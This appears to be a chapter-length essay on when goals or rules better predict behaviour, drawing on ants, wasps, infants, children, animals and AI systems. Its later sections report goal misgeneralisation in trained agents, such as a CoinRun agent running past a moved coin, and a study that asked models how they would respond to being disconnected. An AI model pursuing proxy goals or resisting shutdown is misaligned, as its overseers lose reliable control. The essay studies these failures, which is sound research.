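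This shift from places to turns is common but not universal. Goodman reports that stress, such as that caused by the smell of a predator, makes rats rely more on turns. In mazes filled with water, some rats rely on turns first and places later. Some evidence suggests that only male rats make the usual shift.

The results of devaluation experiments mostly match those of the maze tests. Rats that have learned a place tend to stop going there once the food makes them ill, while rats that have learned a turn tend to keep making it. In one experiment, mice with long training kept running from their usual starting arm after the food had been devalued, but they relied less on the old turn when they started from the opposite arm. The unfamiliar starting point may have made them consider the food's new value. If so, a habit predicts behaviour well only while the surroundings stay the same.

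A rat can go to the right place without knowing the layout. If the room has one conspicuous landmark, the rat can find the food by running towards it, which is a simple response to a stimulus. Later experimenters therefore put several objects around the maze. Even then, a correct turn shows only that the rat could adjust to this one change, and the rats on day 16 could no longer make that adjustment unaided.

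### Desert ants on stilts

Saharan desert ants wander in search of food, sometimes for more than 100 metres, and then run straight home. They have usually never travelled this line, so the goal of getting home predicts their path better than a habit of retracing their steps does. They find the way by keeping track of how far they have walked in each direction, using the sun and the pattern of light in the sky to tell direction.

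In 2006, three biologists from Ulm and Zürich tested whether the ants measure distance by their strides. They trained ants to walk 10 metres from their nest to a feeder along a metal channel. They then caught ants at the feeder and either glued pig bristles to their legs as stilts or cut their legs short. Each ant got a piece of food and started home in a parallel channel that had no nest in it. When an ant has run as far as it expects to, it makes a U-turn and paces back and forth looking for the entrance, so the biologists could see where it expected the nest to be.

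| Legs | Typical search point, legs changed at the feeder | Typical search point after a later trip out on the changed legs |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Ants with normal legs searched at 10.20 metres. There were 25 ants in each group.

An observer who knew only that the ants wanted to get home would have predicted that they would all stop at about 10 metres. Saying that the ants on stilts still wanted to get home but had a false belief about how far they had come explains nothing if the observer infers that belief from where they stopped. The observer could do the same for any ant that stops in the wrong place. If the ants on stilts had stopped at 6 metres, for example, the observer could have given them a different false belief.

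The biologists' version was better because it specified where the belief came from. If an ant tracks how many strides it takes on the way out and expects to take the same number back, lengthening its legs before the return should make it overshoot, and shortening them should make it undershoot. The error should disappear once the ant has also made the outward journey on its new legs, since both journeys then use the same stride. These predictions follow from how the belief forms, without looking at where the ants stopped, and all of them were correct. It is fair to defend an attribution by adding a false belief when the belief has an independent source like this and leads to further predictions that could fail.

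The sizes of the errors fitted less well. Stilts lengthened the ants' strides by about 14 per cent, so if the ants had simply counted strides, they would have gone about 11.6 metres. They went nearly 4 metres further. Faster ants take longer strides, so the biologists recalculated assuming a speed of 0.48 metres a second and predicted 14.25 metres. But these ants had averaged only 0.29 metres a second on their way home. This adjustment comes closer than the rest of the argument to explaining away a failed prediction. In a follow-up a year later, the biologists measured how stride length varied with stride frequency for each kind of leg, and reported that the corrected predictions matched the distances.

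The stilts experiment also doesn't settle whether the ants are better described by a goal or by a rule. The rule "Take as many strides back as you took out, then search" predicts every result in the table. A goal with a suitable false belief predicts the same results, but only because the observer has built the stride counter into the belief. Assuming a goal does make it quick to predict that an undisturbed ant will end up near its nest, whatever route it took out. Predicting how the ant will go wrong requires knowing how it measures distance. According to *Two distance memories in desert ants*, the ant also has a second gauge, based on how the ground moves past its eyes, so even the stride counter doesn't fully describe what the ant "believes".

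### The digger wasp's inspection

A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside. She then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In the best-known version of the story, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

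Dennett used the story repeatedly over about thirty years, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems thoughtful but is mechanical. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the observation in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions with one wasp, but when he tested another colony of the same species, the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after two or three attempts.

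Later observers also got mixed results. Around 1900, George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on three days. She gave up the extra visit after they had moved her prey four times on two of the days and seven times on the other. In the 1930s and 1940s, Gerard Baerends found that a related species could repeat the visit up to twenty times before changing its behaviour. Walter Teschner reported in 1959 that another species stopped after three or four.

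Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to fifteen different positions. Twelve wasps repeated the visit every time, ten broke out of the loop, five stopped looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. When she then put the prey back where the wasp had left it, the wasps always pulled it in. The rule "if the prey has moved, start again" therefore predicts the first few trials well, but it eventually fails for many wasps.

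The visit may not be useless either. Teschner noticed that some wasps use it to turn round inside the burrow, so they come out facing the prey and can grab it. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in the wrong way round. These accounts explain the behaviour by what it usually achieves, but they don't show that a wasp on her fifteenth visit has any such purpose in mind. A fixed rule that usually prevents jams would explain the visits equally well.

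Wasps that repeat this step can be flexible about other steps. Baerends and his wife changed the contents of artificial nests and found that a wasp's early inspection of a nest determines how many caterpillars she brings to it later. *Ammophila pubescens*, the wasp studied in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, delays bringing food if her egg has not hatched and abandons the nest if she finds parasites. Someone who assumed from the cricket test that all digger wasp behaviour is rigid would do badly at predicting how she feeds her young.

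Keijzer found that the story lost its complications as people retold it. Most cognitive scientists quote the engineer Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version, which leaves out the Peckhams' contrary result. Wooldridge seems to have taken the story from a popular biology book that gave that result in the same paragraph. People can be selective about evidence that behaviour is mechanical, just as they can about evidence that it is purposeful.

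### Where infants look for a hidden toy

In the A-not-B task, an experimenter hides a toy in one of two wells, A, and lets an infant retrieve it. After a few rounds, the experimenter hides the toy in the other well, B, while the infant watches. *Connecting the Dots* describes how infants of about eight to ten months often reach for A again. By about twelve months, they usually reach for B.

The mistake looks like the rat's old turn, since the infant wants the toy, has just seen where it went, and repeats the movement that used to work. But the infant might have forgotten where the toy is, or might not understand that it can be in a new place. Jean Piaget, who devised the task, favoured an explanation closer to the last, that infants of this age have an incomplete idea of objects.

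Piaget's explanation does not account for the effect of a short wait. *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes an experiment in which ten-month-olds made more errors when they had to wait five seconds than when they could reach at once. According to *A Pragmatic Turn in the Study of Early Executive Functions*, Adele Diamond found that infants who made the error stopped making it when she cut the delay to two or three seconds. She concluded that infants must both remember the new location and hold back the movement that succeeded before. On this account, the infant's goal is intact, but its memory of the new location is too weak to overcome a strong tendency to repeat the earlier movement.

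Topal, Gergely and colleagues (2008), in *Infants' perseverative search errors are induced by pragmatic misinterpretation*, proposed instead that infants may take the hiding as a lesson about where such toys belong, because adults usually look at them and talk to them while hiding the toy. When the experimenter hid the toy without these signals, the error rate among ten-month-olds fell from 81 to 41 per cent. If the proposal is right, many of the infants who reached for A were applying what they thought they had been taught.

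But the signals could affect memory instead. Spencer, Dineva and Smith (2009), in *Comment on "Infants' Perseverative Search Errors Are Induced by Pragmatic Misinterpretation"*, suggested that infants encode the hiding places more weakly when an adult is engaging with them. Their computer simulation of memory and reaching used this idea to reproduce the results without assuming that the adult was teaching the infants anything. Dogs make the same kind of mistake. Topál, Gergely and colleagues (2009), in *Differential sensitivity to human communication in dogs, wolves and human infants*, reported that dogs erred on 75 per cent of trials with communicative signals, 39 per cent without them and 17 per cent when no person hid the object. So an effect of social signals does not by itself show that an infant is learning a general fact about toys.

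Another experiment makes it less likely that either the lesson or the false belief fully explains the error. In 1999, the psychologist Linda Smith and her colleagues reported that infants make the error even when no toy is hidden and the experimenter only waves the lids. The infants also made fewer errors if they sat for the A trials and stood for the B trials. Posture plausibly affects the memory of a particular reach, but it wouldn't obviously affect a belief about where the toy is.

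These explanations can be combined, and no single one seems to be enough, since 41 per cent of errors remained without social signals. The infant's recent reaches and the length of the delay predict the next reach better than the infant's wish for the toy does. The wish still predicts that the infant will reach for a well, and if the delay is short, it is also a good guide to which one.

### Sorting by the old rule

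Older children can repeat an earlier response even when they can say what they ought to do. In a card-sorting task that Philip Zelazo and his colleagues reported in 1996, a child sorts pictures into two trays, one marked with a red rabbit and one with a blue boat. The cards show blue rabbits and red boats, so each card matches one tray by colour and the other by shape. The child first sorts them by colour. The experimenter then switches to the shape game, telling the child that rabbits now go with the rabbit and boats with the boat.

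Most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour, even though they point to the correct tray when the experimenter asks where the rabbits go in the shape game. Many four-year-olds and most five-year-olds switch. Zelazo and his colleagues found that sorting a single card by the first rule could be enough to make children persist with it. "Habit", in the sense of a response built up by long repetition, is therefore a poor description of the children's behaviour, unlike a rat's turn after two weeks of training.

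The question about rabbits is easier than the sorting because it mentions only shape, so answering it correctly doesn't show that these children have the right objective and belief but fail to act on them. In 2001, Yuko Munakata and Benjamin Yerys asked three-year-olds questions that mentioned both colour and shape, such as where a red boat goes in the shape game. The children did about as badly on these questions as on the cards. Their knowledge of the new rule seems to have been too weak to override the old one when the two conflicted, whether they were answering or sorting.

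Other changes help children to switch. In one experiment, more three-year-olds sorted correctly when they had to name the shape on each card before placing it. An observer can therefore predict a child's sorting better by asking how much the situation draws attention to the feature that now matters than by assuming either that the child wants to follow the rules or that the child repeats the first rule.

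### Copying steps that do nothing

In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box. The demonstrator first pushed a stick into a hole in the top, then used it to get the reward through an opening in the front. The first step achieved nothing because of a barrier inside the box. Chimpanzees generally copied both steps when the box was opaque and hid the barrier, but mostly skipped the useless step when the box was transparent. The children tended to copy both steps with either box.

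The objective of getting the reward with as little effort as possible predicts the chimpanzees' behaviour better than the children's. The opaque box is important evidence because it shows that the chimpanzees could copy the first step, and did so when they could not tell it was useless. Copying it then was reasonable for an animal that only wanted the food.

Children may copy useless steps, a behaviour psychologists call over-imitation, because they believe the steps are necessary. Derek Lyons and two colleagues argued for this explanation in 2007. They first trained children aged three to five to point out which of an adult's actions were silly and unnecessary, and praised them for getting it right. The children still copied useless steps with new puzzle objects, even when they were told to avoid anything silly, and even when they thought the experiment was over and they only had to check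 that a toy was in its place.

Lyons and his colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an object as part of how it works. This tendency is an independent source of the children's false belief, as the stride counter is for the ants. The psychologists tested a further prediction of this explanation and found that children copied the useless action much less when it was on a separate object that did not touch the one containing the toy. Children could evidently leave out a step if they saw that it could have no physical effect.

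A rival explanation is that copying serves a social goal. A child may want to be like the demonstrator, or may think this is the proper way to open the box. Because a vague social goal could excuse any useless action, this explanation needs to predict when copying will increase and when it will stop, and in some experiments it does. Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank showed children one adult who included useless steps and another who left them out. The children copied the useless steps more when the adult who had used them stayed in the room. In other experiments, children protested when a puppet skipped a useless step, as if it had broken a rule.

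A wish to please the adult does not easily explain why children in Lyons's experiments copied even when they thought nobody was testing them. They could still have been following what they took to be the proper procedure. The social and causal explanations probably each apply to some children in some settings. Both still treat the child as pursuing an objective, but they change what that objective is or what the child believes. "Copy what the adult did" remains the simplest rule for predicting what children do with puzzle boxes, though it does not by itself explain why the separate object made a difference.

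### An agent that ran past the coin

The same difficulty arises with agents trained by reward. CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and his colleagues moved the coin elsewhere and found that the trained agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

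This is a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what training was meant to teach. The agent still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, so it had kept its skills. Predicting its behaviour from the reward would have worked throughout training but failed as soon as the coin moved. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common.

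The experiment shows that getting the coin is a poor description of the agent's objective, but it doesn't establish what the objective was. "Get to the end of the level" and "keep moving right and avoid obstacles" both fit. Starting the agent near the right-hand end, with the only way out on its left, could distinguish them, because an agent with the first objective would turn left and an agent with the second would not. The 2022 result therefore shows more clearly that the agent applied good skills to the wrong target than that it had a target of its own.

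Langosco and his colleagues also trained an agent to open chests that each needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When there were more keys than chests, the agent went on collecting keys it could not use. The extra keys added no reward, but the agent had not learned in training to distinguish useful keys from spare ones.

### A language model and a useless key

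*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a similar test of GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers showed the model a whole maze as a grid of text symbols and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one step at a time. It chose optimal moves about 97 per cent of the time in the smallest mazes, 7 squares wide, and about 79 per cent in the largest, 15 squares wide.

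The researchers then changed the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them by 90 degrees, swapping the start with the goal, or exchanging rows and columns. In 300 comparisons for each change, they found no significant difference in how often the model succeeded or chose optimal moves. This is evidence against the model having learned fixed routes that worked only in particular layouts.

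Comparing averages could still miss some habits. If the goals were spread evenly in all directions, reflecting the mazes would help a model that was better at moving right than left in some mazes and hurt it in others, and the effects would cancel out. Comparing its accuracy for each direction separately would be a better test of such a bias.

In one set of mazes, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to collect a key first. It succeeded in every run, and about 99 per cent of its moves were optimal. Fetching a key often means moving away from the goal, so a rule such as "always move closer to the goal" would have done badly. The assigned task and the rules about doors predicted the model's moves very well.

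The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it collected the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In a third set of mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model collected that key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Because the paths were equally short, this result shows a preference between equally good routes and isn't evidence against the model pursuing its assigned task. The model succeeded slightly less often when the key was there (71.4 per cent of runs) than when it wasn't (75.5 per cent), but with about a hundred pairs of runs, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

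The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with its instructions. The prompt may also be responsible, because it explained how keys and doors worked and stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open the door. A model that gave too much weight to this instruction might collect the key even when the maze had no door. Removing the explanation from the prompt, or replacing the key with a symbol that has no meaning in games, would help distinguish these two causes.

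### Looking for the model's map

A model might make a wrong move in a maze because it represents the maze incorrectly. To check this, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best kind of probe identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions but located walls poorly.

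On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the map that the probe had recovered. As with the ants, the model may have been heading for the goal with a mistaken idea of where things were. This explanation is fair in principle, because the evidence for the mistaken belief comes from inside the model and not from the move that the belief has to explain.

The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, though. Some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by luck. Overall, the real maze predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map did, with about 87 per cent of moves optimal in the real maze and 82.5 per cent on the map. The researchers attribute this to the blurred positions on the map, and the map did better when they allowed up to ten possible positions for the model and the goal. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for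 any move to count as correct.

The probes also found signs of planning. After the model had reasoned about a maze, a probe could predict its next move 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41.5 per cent before the reasoning and 25 per cent by guessing. It could predict the next five moves correctly at most about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by guessing. The accuracy of the probes' map of the maze fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the reasoning. The model may have been representing its next step more than its surroundings.

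A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The researchers therefore replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in one layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer at once did change the move, but this alters so much of the activity that the result shows little about which part mattered. The probes make it more plausible that the model works from a rough map and a short plan, but they don't show that either one produces its moves.

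The useless key closely resembles the useless step with the puzzle box. The child and the model can both do the task, but they sometimes add a step that the stated goal doesn't require. The extra step would normally be worth taking, since adults rarely demonstrate pointless actions and keys in mazes usually open something.

But the child has watched a person perform the step, and the model has not. Children copy more or less depending on who is in the room, and some object when others leave the step out. Nobody has shown anything comparable for the model and its key, so the similarity is no evidence that the model has a social goal or has learned a norm. It also doesn't show that the model has a goal of collecting keys. In the mazes without a door, the model left the key alone in 83 per cent of runs, which the assigned task predicts and a strong preference for keys does not.

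## Tests of whether choices are consistent

Researchers could call the language model's key useless because they had set the task themselves. Often an observer doesn't know what an agent is trying to achieve, but can still check whether its choices contradict each other. An optimiser with a fixed objective shouldn't rank muffins above apples in one shop and apples above muffins in the next. Economists developed revealed-preference tests to check for such contradictions.

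### A child with six tokens

Suppose apples cost 1 token and muffins cost 2, and a child with 6 tokens buys three muffins. The next day the prices are swapped, and she spends 6 tokens on three apples. On the first day she could have bought three apples and a muffin for 5 tokens, so if she likes having more snacks, she must prefer three muffins to three apples. By the same reasoning, her second purchase implies the opposite preference, because she could have bought three muffins and an apple for 5 tokens. If she always likes having more snacks, no fixed set of preferences can explain both purchases.

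A contradiction can also involve several purchases, as when someone picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers both cases. A shopper directly reveals a preference for x over y by buying x when she could have afforded y, and indirectly reveals one when a chain of such purchases links x to y. She violates GARP if she reveals a preference for x over y, directly or indirectly, but also buys y when x would have cost less.

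Economists have proved that choices satisfying GARP always fit some utility function that rises with the amount of each good. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious a violation is, with 1 meaning no waste. On the first day, the child could have spent just 3 of her 6 tokens on the three apples that she chose over muffins on the second day. She therefore wasted half her money and scores 0.5.

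A child who always wants whatever is most expensive would fail GARP, even though her taste never changes, because GARP excludes objectives that depend on prices. Some such restriction is necessary, since an observer who allows every possible objective will never find a contradiction.

### Children choosing crisps and juice

*GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) reported a test of schoolchildren and economics students. Each participant saw eleven lists of three to seven combinations of crisps and fruit juice, and circled a favourite on each. The researchers then picked one list and gave the participant the combination circled there, so participants had a reason to choose honestly on every list.

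| Group | Participants | Average number of choices that violated GARP | Participants with no violations | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged about 7 | 31 | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Aged about 11 | 42 | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Students, about 21 | 55 | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choice | 10,000 | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

The simulation picked each combination as often as the real participants had. Even the seven-year-olds were much more consistent than the simulation, and their mistakes were mostly minor. The eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as the students. Eleven-year-olds with higher mathematics scores had slightly fewer violations, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

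Comparing the results with random choice is important because some sets of prices make contradictions almost impossible. Prices in ordinary shops change so little that even a careless shopper would rarely contradict herself, so household records are weak evidence of consistency. Other tests are harder to pass. When the economist Reinhard Sippel had 42 students choose among eight goods at ten sets of prices, 24 of them (57 per cent) violated GARP. In another experiment, where students divided money between themselves and somebody else, only 9 per cent did. The percentage of people classed as rational therefore depends on the test as well as on the people.

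Harbaugh and colleagues had first planned to compare the children with economics lecturers and graduate students. These adults knew the theory and later admitted that they had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing violations. Most had picked combinations at the ends of the lists, with as much as possible of one snack, because they knew this would satisfy GARP. An observer who fitted a utility function to their choices would have missed their aim of looking rational to other economists, concluded that they cared about only one of the two snacks, and made poor predictions of what they ate for lunch.

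### Pigeons and rats on a budget

Experimenters can test whether animals choose consistently by changing how many pecks or presses it takes to get food, much like changing its price. *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (Kagel and Battalio, 1980) describes such a test with four pigeons. Once a bird had settled on an amount of pecking, the experimenters gave it free food equal to half of what it usually earned and halved the amount it earned per peck.

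Suppose a pigeon pecks 4,000 times for 100 helpings of grain, or 40 pecks per helping. The terms then change so that it gets 50 helpings free and must peck 80 times for each additional one. It can still get 100 helpings for 4,000 pecks, but 5,000 pecks now bring only 112.5 helpings instead of 125. If it now pecked more than 4,000 times, it would be choosing something worse than an option it had already turned down. A consistent pigeon should therefore peck the same amount or less, and all four pigeons tested pecked less. The result held in further tests, except at the highest rate of grain per peck, where the birds' behaviour was unstable.

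Harbaugh and colleagues report that across experiments of this kind, 87 per cent of rats and 81 per cent of pigeons consumed less of a good when its price rose and the experimenters adjusted the animals' income to compensate. They point out that this test is much easier than the tests used on people. A bird could also pass it without comparing any options, by pecking less when each peck yields less food and less again when it has already eaten.

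Kagel and Battalio also reported failures. One rat could buy root beer or a drink mix. It changed how much root beer it drank when the prices changed, but did not fully return to its old level when the old prices came back, perhaps because it had formed a habit. In an earlier experiment, hungry and thirsty rats had to buy both food and water. After a sharp change in prices, they repeatedly left part of their allowance unspent and lost weight, contrary to the assumption that they would get the most out of their budget.

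### Two monkeys and their juice

All these tests look for contradictions in choices an agent has already made. Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, also predicted new choices. Two rhesus monkeys chose between two pairs of drinks on a touchscreen, where the height of a bar showed how much of each drink they would get. The researchers adjusted the amounts until a monkey chose both pairs equally often. One monkey treated grape juice as worth about twice as much as the same amount of blackcurrant juice.

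The researchers used many such trades to draw curves joining combinations that a monkey should like equally. They then tested 228 combinations that they had not used to fit the curves. The amount at which the monkey was indifferent differed from the prediction by an average of 0.02 ml when the new point lay on a fitted curve, and by 0.04 ml when they had left the whole curve out. These predictions were accurate, but they cover only two animals, which had practised for months with the same display and similar drinks.

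In various tests of whether the monkeys ranked pairs in a consistent order, they chose against that order in up to 13 per cent of trials. If the researchers had treated each choice as final, they would have found both monkeys inconsistent. Instead, they counted a pair as preferred if the monkey chose it more often, which allows for noise in much the same way as the Boltzmann rule does.

The monkeys' tastes also changed within a day. After drinking at least 100 ml of grape juice, they would give up less blackcurrant juice to get more grape juice. A utility function fitted before they drank that much would need adjusting afterwards, just as the value of food changed for the rats in devaluation experiments.

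Choices between gambles were harder to fit. If two gambles share a part, changing that part in the same way in both should not affect which gamble is better. In *Risky choice*, three rhesus monkeys rarely reversed their preference after such a change, but the strength of the preference often shifted substantially. A model in which the monkeys gave distorted weights to probabilities predicted their choices better than one in which they maximised expected utility. So an observer who knows an agent's tastes can still mispredict a risky choice by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility.

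### When an extra option changes the choice

Someone who prefers coffee to tea should still prefer coffee to tea when the café adds cocoa. Biologists call choices regular if adding an option never makes an existing one chosen more often. According to Bateson et al. (2002), the few experiments that had tested for violations of rationality in animals had all found some.

In one experiment, grey jays, which store food for later, could take one raisin from 28 cm inside a tube, two from 42 cm, or three from 56 cm. Every bird preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but none preferred one to three. No fixed ranking of the three options can produce this pattern, but the rule "take the nearer food unless the other tube holds at least two more raisins" can. Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, found that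 adding a third option also changed both jays' and honeybees' preferences between the original two.

Hummingbirds showed a similar effect with artificial flowers. The birds chose between a small, sweet flower (15 microlitres of 40 per cent sugar solution) and a large, less sweet one (45 microlitres at 30 per cent). When experimenters added a decoy that was worse than the small flower in both volume and sweetness, the birds' preference for the large flower grew stronger.

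*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* offers an explanation in which the birds' choices are rational. The large flower gave them the most energy per second and the decoy the least, and they spent about a fifth of their visits on the decoy. If they split the other visits evenly, these decoy visits would lower their average intake from roughly 87 joules a second to 81. Birds short of energy have more reason to favour the most rewarding flower. The same researchers tested this idea on starlings and found that decoy effects appeared or disappeared depending on whether the birds' energy state differed between the two situations.

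The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and their colleagues have shown that an extra option can also carry information about how much other food is available. Suppose a seed gives a bird 3 units of energy and takes 1 minute to eat, while a nut gives 8 units and takes 4 minutes. The net value of each is its energy minus what the bird could have found elsewhere in the same time. In a poor wood, where the bird could find 1 unit a minute, the nut is worth 8 − 4 = 4 and the seed 3 − 1 = 2. In a rich wood, where it could find 2 units a minute, the nut is worth 8 − 8 = 0 and the seed 3 − 2 = 1. Suppose also that a poor sort of berry grows only in rich woods. The best policy is then to take the nut when there are no berries and the seed when there are, without ever eating a berry. The same policy looks irrational in an aviary, because the experimenter supplies the berries and they no longer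 indicate a rich wood.

In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) let starlings choose between two options that might or might not deliver food after a delay. The birds preferred the option with the lower chance of food if it signalled immediately whether food was coming, even though they could not act on the signal and got less food as a result. In the wild, early bad news is valuable because a predator can abandon a hopeless chase and start another. This also explains why the preference disappeared when the signal came just before the outcome, too late to save a predator any time.

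These replies are good when they lead to predictions that could fail. Biologists sometimes go further and assume that the animal must be optimising something. Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, showed that a food the animals could not get affected which of the other foods they chose, even in their own habitat. They acknowledge that this appears to contradict the premise that foragers make optimal choices, but conclude that the two "cannot be contradictory". If no result could count against optimality, calling the choices optimal wouldn't help predict them.

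A simple mechanism can explain some violations without reference to the agent's goal. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, millimetre-long worms preferred one smell to another by about two to one. When the researchers added a third smell, that ratio reversed, although only a tenth of the worms went to the new smell. The researchers traced such effects to the way smells interact within single sensory neurons. Someone could predict the reversal from knowledge of those neurons, but not from knowing only that the worms were looking for food.

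Consistency evidently doesn't require a sophisticated mind, because fruit flies, unlike grey jays, choose consistently. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that males ranked females from different genetic lines in a single consistent order, and that this ranking helped them have more offspring.

### Fitting utilities to a language model's answers

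Mantas Mazeika and colleagues applied revealed preference to language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described two outcomes, asked a model which it would prefer, and made it answer A or B. After many such questions, they fitted a utility to each outcome using a formula from psychology that allows for noise:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x 76 per cent of the time.

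Larger models were more coherent. They were less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and the fitted utilities described their choices better. In open-ended questions, they also picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more often.

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found much less stability when they examined the survey questions that researchers use to measure which culture's values a model shares. The model's answers changed with the questions' format and wording, and its agreement with a culture on some issues poorly predicted its agreement on held-out issues.

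Both results can be true, because a model can rank outcomes consistently in one format and rank them differently in another. Forced choices may also make an effect of wording look like a preference. If a model has no preference and always answers A, asking each question in both orders reveals this, since each outcome then wins half the time. But if one outcome's description contains a more appealing word, that outcome will win in both orders and against many other outcomes. The fitted utilities will then look coherent, and only rewording the descriptions will expose the problem.

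As a modest check, Harbaugh and colleagues showed their lists in four different orders, which made no significant difference. A language model needs more thorough checks because it receives nothing when it picks an outcome, whereas a child who circles a bag of crisps expects to eat them. The model's answers may show what it would bring about if it could, or just what its persona would say when asked. Both possibilities would produce the same answers on the questionnaire, even though they lead to different predictions about what the model would do with a bank account.

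### Errors that change from run to run

Researchers can also give a model the same task many times and see whether it fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this to find out whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by doing something different each time. They split a model's errors into two parts and measured the share that comes from variation:

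Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Suppose a model writes a program that should pass four tests. If the program fails the same test on every run, its average squared error is 0.25, all of which is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. If it instead fails one test on each run, with all four equally likely, the average squared error is still 0.25. Each test now passes 75 per cent of the time, so the squared bias is 0.25² = 0.0625, the variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the error-incoherence is 0.1875 / 0.25 = 75 per cent. The version for multiple-choice questions is based on probabilities. Its bias is the distance from the right answer to the model's average answer, and its variance is how far single answers stray from that average.

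The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in mid-2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each question usually received at least 30 answers. When asked about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

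The clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this by itself, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent, though about equally accurate. This comparison helps, but the range of plausible wrong answers could still explain the result. A question may have one wrong answer that looks right at a glance and several others that someone could come to believe after long reasoning. Longer attempts would then vary more, no matter who made them.

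Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as inconsistent or slightly more so. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent can't average over actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser. Each network learned to predict the optimiser's next step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and then had to continue from its own predictions. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The networks therefore improved more at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably, even though they were trained only to copy an optimiser.

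### Whether inconsistent errors mean inconsistent goals

The paper grew out of a 2023 survey by one of its researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Volunteers with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning listed 60 organisms, people, institutions and machine-learning models. Five raters sorted the list by intelligence, and six sorted it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models, the entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent.

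The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but very little about coherence. This is unsurprising, since the instructions asked them to consider how well a single utility function explained the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". These criteria can give different answers. A large company, for example, may pursue dozens of goals without undermining any of them. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that people may see less coherence in a crow than in a sea anemone only because they understand less of what the crow is doing. The survey is evidence about how scientists perceive intelligent things, but it can't show whether a utility function would predict a crow's behaviour.

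Hägele and colleagues replaced these impressions with measurements, and concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a response on the forum LessWrong, objects that their measure has little to do with the coherence of goals. The measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, however rare its errors are. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 almost never fails and could pursue a goal extremely effectively, yet nearly all of its error counts as incoherent. By the same measure, a rock or a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent.

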